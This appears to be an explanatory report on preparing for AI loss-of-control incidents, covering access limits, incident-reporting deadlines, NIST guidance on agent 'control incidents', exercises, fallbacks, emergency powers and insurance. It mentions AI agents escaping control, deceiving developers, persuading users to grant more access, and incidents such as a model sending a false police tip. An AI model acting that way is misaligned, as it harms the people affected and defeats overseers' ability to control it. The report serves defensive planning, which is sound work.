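American officials already rate cyberattacks on a scale that doesn't require exact loss estimates. At its top level, "black", an attack poses an imminent threat to widespread critical services, the stability of the government or American lives. *The US has drawn up emergency plans for a catastrophic Level 5*, a Newsweek report from late 2026 reposted on the blog seemorerocks, describes plans for responding to such an attack. A similar scale for AI agents would need to start earlier, because an agent may be hard to remove by the time hospitals and power stations are failing.

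Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also recommend that governments consider requiring incident reports, protect whistleblowers, track computing resources and help secure models against theft.

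### Limiting what a system can reach

Apollo Research's Playbook, the study that priced 12 loss-of-control scenarios, also gives advice for people who do not know how capable or well aligned a system is. Stix and colleagues tell them to look at three things they can control. The deployment context is the job the system does and where it does it. Affordances are the means it has of affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it is allowed to do with those means.

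Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to schedule appointments. The hospital can make the worst case smaller, without estimating it, by restricting what the agent can do. The agent needs the calendar but not the pharmacy's ordering system, so the hospital should not connect the agent to that system. If the agent must read email to learn of cancellations, the hospital can let it read messages but not send them. The hospital should also ask what else would fail if the calendar did, which doesn't require an estimate of the worst case either.

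Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes contexts. They think people should never deploy AI in some roles, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. They also warn that a future system might persuade its users to give it more access.

Restrictions make a system less useful, and Stix and colleagues doubt that they will last. They expect more capable systems and competition between companies and countries to lead people to grant wider access. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or "pure malfunction", an error that occurs without any wrong aim. Since nobody can rule out both with certainty, they conclude that every deployment carries some risk.

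Recent progress supports the premise that capabilities will keep rising. The premise about access is less certain, because governments sometimes resist the pressure. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline in June 2026. One of them, Mythos, later returned in limited form with added safeguards. This is evidence that governments can restrict access, and that restrictions tend to loosen.

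The argument is weakest where it relies on pure malfunction. Knight Capital's faulty trading software did nothing to avoid detection or shutdown. A malfunction could cause great damage by spreading through connected systems before anyone reacted, but it is harder to see how it could permanently withstand determined efforts to stop it. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect a damaging loss of control than a permanent one.

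"Eventually" also assumes that the annual risk won't fall quickly enough. If the chance of a loss of control stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of one happening within a century is about 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if safeguards cut the annual chance by a tenth each year from that level, the chance that one ever happens is less than 10 per cent. Commercial flying became much safer over many decades, though it did so by learning from crashes.

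Stix and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the precautionary principle, so the conclusion works better as a planning assumption than as a forecast. They recommend modeling threats, setting rules for acceptable uses, testing and monitoring systems, limiting what those systems can do, and writing emergency plans that officials can carry out easily, all of which are sensible even if the state of vulnerability never arrives.

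### Reporting deadlines

Responders can act only if someone tells them about an incident. Several laws and codes now set deadlines for developers.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

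In California, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to produce such behaviour. A developer might therefore not have to report the kind of harmless escape that responders could learn the most from.

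These deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, but OpenAI took 54 of those days to discover it. A 15-day deadline could have shortened only the remaining 30 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives two more cases. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

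On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test highly capable agents. Their guidance fills part of the gap in definitions that RAND found. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable risk of it.

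The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developers' security. Developers should grade incidents by severity, hold drills and use outside auditors. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones, restarting only after checking that the improved controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying what the agent did. They should also tell the organisations affected. The Mitiga executive complains that the guidance is aimed at AI companies and leaves potential victims to work out their own defences.

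### What the exercises test

In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies talk through an imagined crisis to find out who would do what. CISA held the first US government exercise on AI incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 experts, according to SecurityWeek. It focused on security threats to AI systems and the systems that depend on them. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft handbook for sharing information. Both exercises were mainly useful for preparing for attacks on AI systems, rather than for a loss of control, in which the AI system is the source of the attack.

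NIST has since looked at that case too, in a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. The more than 400 attendees doubted that ordinary procedures would work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they warned agents may fail faster than people can respond. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, responders usually isolate the affected computer, but an agent may be using many connected services, so responders may have to withdraw its access rights everywhere. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what happened, because an AI system can act differently under similar conditions. NIST plans new guidance and more exercises.

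RAND runs exercises at a higher political level in a series called "Day After AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis that also indicates where AI is heading. Unlike a technical drill, this tests whether leaders can make decisions under uncertainty.

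An exercise helps only if someone acts on the results. In 2019, the US government simulated an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It revealed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over who was in charge, and both problems remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

AI companies are also preparing, in part for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately planning for this reaction. They expect the event to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. They simulate worst cases but concentrate on educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that would follow. Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12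 months. OpenAI said it holds preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Insiders' expectations are weak evidence about timing, but the list of threatened services is useful to anyone deciding what to protect.

Governments have less expertise than AI companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes the US government as playing catch-up with a handful of firms. But the companies' expertise has not always led to good plans. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) quotes the Future of Life Institute's finding that no leading company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. OpenAI has since overhauled its response procedures.

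An incident that crosses borders could also set off a conflict. If an American company's runaway agents attacked a Chinese power grid, China might take it for an act of war. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Such a channel can prevent a misunderstanding only if the government using it knows about the incident and the other government believes its account.

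### Planning by function

A hospital that loses power needs a generator, whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or an AI agent. Planners can therefore start from the services people depend on instead of a list of disasters. The US government's AI Action Plan takes this approach, calling for planning that limits the effects on critical services if AI systems fail (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

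| Function | Possible fallback | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | Radio and satellite links that do not use the public internet | Charged batteries and trained staff |
| Power | Plants that can restart without electricity from the grid | Fuel, and controls that people can work by hand |
| Health care | Generators, stored medicines and paper records | Deliveries of fuel and supplies |
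| Payments | Cash, and card terminals that work offline | Banknotes, and shops that trust they will be paid |

During the April 2025 blackout across Spain and Portugal, for example, phone networks and card payments failed in many places, and hospitals switched to generators long before anyone had established the cause.

This approach can also settle decisions without an estimate of AI risk. Suppose storms, faults and human hackers give a group of hospitals a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its computer systems, at a cost of $100 million. A fallback that prevents the loss is worth $3 million a year, even without counting any risk from AI. If it costs $2 million a year, the hospitals should buy it however much AI adds to the risk.

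The size of the disaster matters again when planners choose how long a fallback must last. A hospital with fuel for three days is prepared for a three-day blackout. Since nobody knows how long an AI-caused failure would last, planners can extend each fallback until extending it further becomes expensive, then look for the next weakest one. They also have to test the fallbacks together, because fuel deliveries depend on phones and payments, and a deliberate attacker could target the backups first.

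Planning by function does little against a gradual loss of human authority, because electricity, hospitals and payments might all work perfectly even if people no longer made the important decisions.

### Can resilience replace prevention?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience the centre of AI policy. They define resilience as acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. For example, defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt.

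They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. If one failed, there would be fewer alternatives and fewer people able to help. Resilience also meets their test that a policy should help whatever the true risk is.

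Critics reply that nobody can recover from an irreversible outcome. If a misaligned system killed everyone, backup generators and trained responders would be useless, so the only choices are to prevent or delay that outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this scenario, partly because they think people can keep control of advanced systems with familiar methods such as auditing and monitoring, but resilience will not make up for it if they are wrong about that.

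The two positions differ less for disasters that develop in stages. An AI agent would probably have to take over computers, obtain money or persuade people to help before it could do permanent harm. Secure software and alert banks would make these steps harder, so resilience against small harms also helps prevent larger ones. This argument fails if the agent could act so quickly or secretly that nobody would notice the early stages.

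Working fallbacks also make it easier to shut AI systems down. A government will hesitate to turn off an AI service if hospitals and payment systems cannot run without it. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models. This power would be much more useful in an economy that could manage for a week without those models, though authorities could not use it to recall models that people have already downloaded.

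Delay and resilience can also support each other. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A year's delay helps most if people use it to repair software and rehearse their plans, because if they do nothing, they will face the same danger a year later.

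### Emergency powers

Preparation can be dangerous too. In October 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that fear of catastrophe could lead officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency exists. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any "man-made" event. Once a governor declares an emergency, the law may let them suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

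Harms of unknown size make this problem worse. People usually judge an emergency measure by comparing its burden with the harm it prevents. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost any measure looks mild, so proportionality no longer sets a limit. Limits then have to be set on the evidence required, how long the emergency can last and which powers it allows.

The Cato Institute proposes limits of this kind. An emergency declaration should require objective findings, for instance by a technical body independent of the company involved, and not just the company's own warning. It should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal should require a new vote and fresh evidence. The law should list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states set limits only after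 governors had used their powers. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days in 2021.

The Cato Institute and RAND worry about opposite mistakes, but both want officials to agree on a trigger in advance. They could still disagree about what evidence it should require. The developer may be the only one able to see the early signs of a loss of control, and independent experts need time to examine them. The Cato Institute says its limits would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but a strict requirement for independent findings might. A law could resolve this by allowing a few narrow measures for several days based on the developer's report alone, such as ordering the developer to shut down its own agents. Anything more would require independent findings.

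### Insurance and state backstops

Insurance can pay for repairs, lost business and injuries after a contained incident, and it can also help prevent one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that if insurance makes those who create a risk bear its expected cost, they have a financial reason to reduce it. An insurer might charge a developer less for good monitoring or refuse to cover one that does not hold drills.

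Insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $200 million. If every customer uses the same AI model and a single fault affects them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Few insurers could survive that year, and without data on past losses they can't be sure that the chance of a claim is 1 per cent.

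Governments sometimes cover losses that are too large for insurers. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the government pays 80 per cent of insured losses above each insurer's deductible, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year. The programme would probably not cover damage caused by a misaligned agent, because the law only applies to acts that a person commits to coerce the public or the government. A similar programme for AI could pay for rebuilding after a disaster that caused tens of billions of dollars in damage. It could also give developers less reason to be careful, unless they paid for the cover.

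Extinction is uninsurable because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Even a disaster that people survived could cost far more than any court could recover, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers for such risks in advance. When a smaller accident showed that a far larger one could have happened, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. To set the amount, a court would have to estimate how likely the larger accident was and how much harm it would have done.
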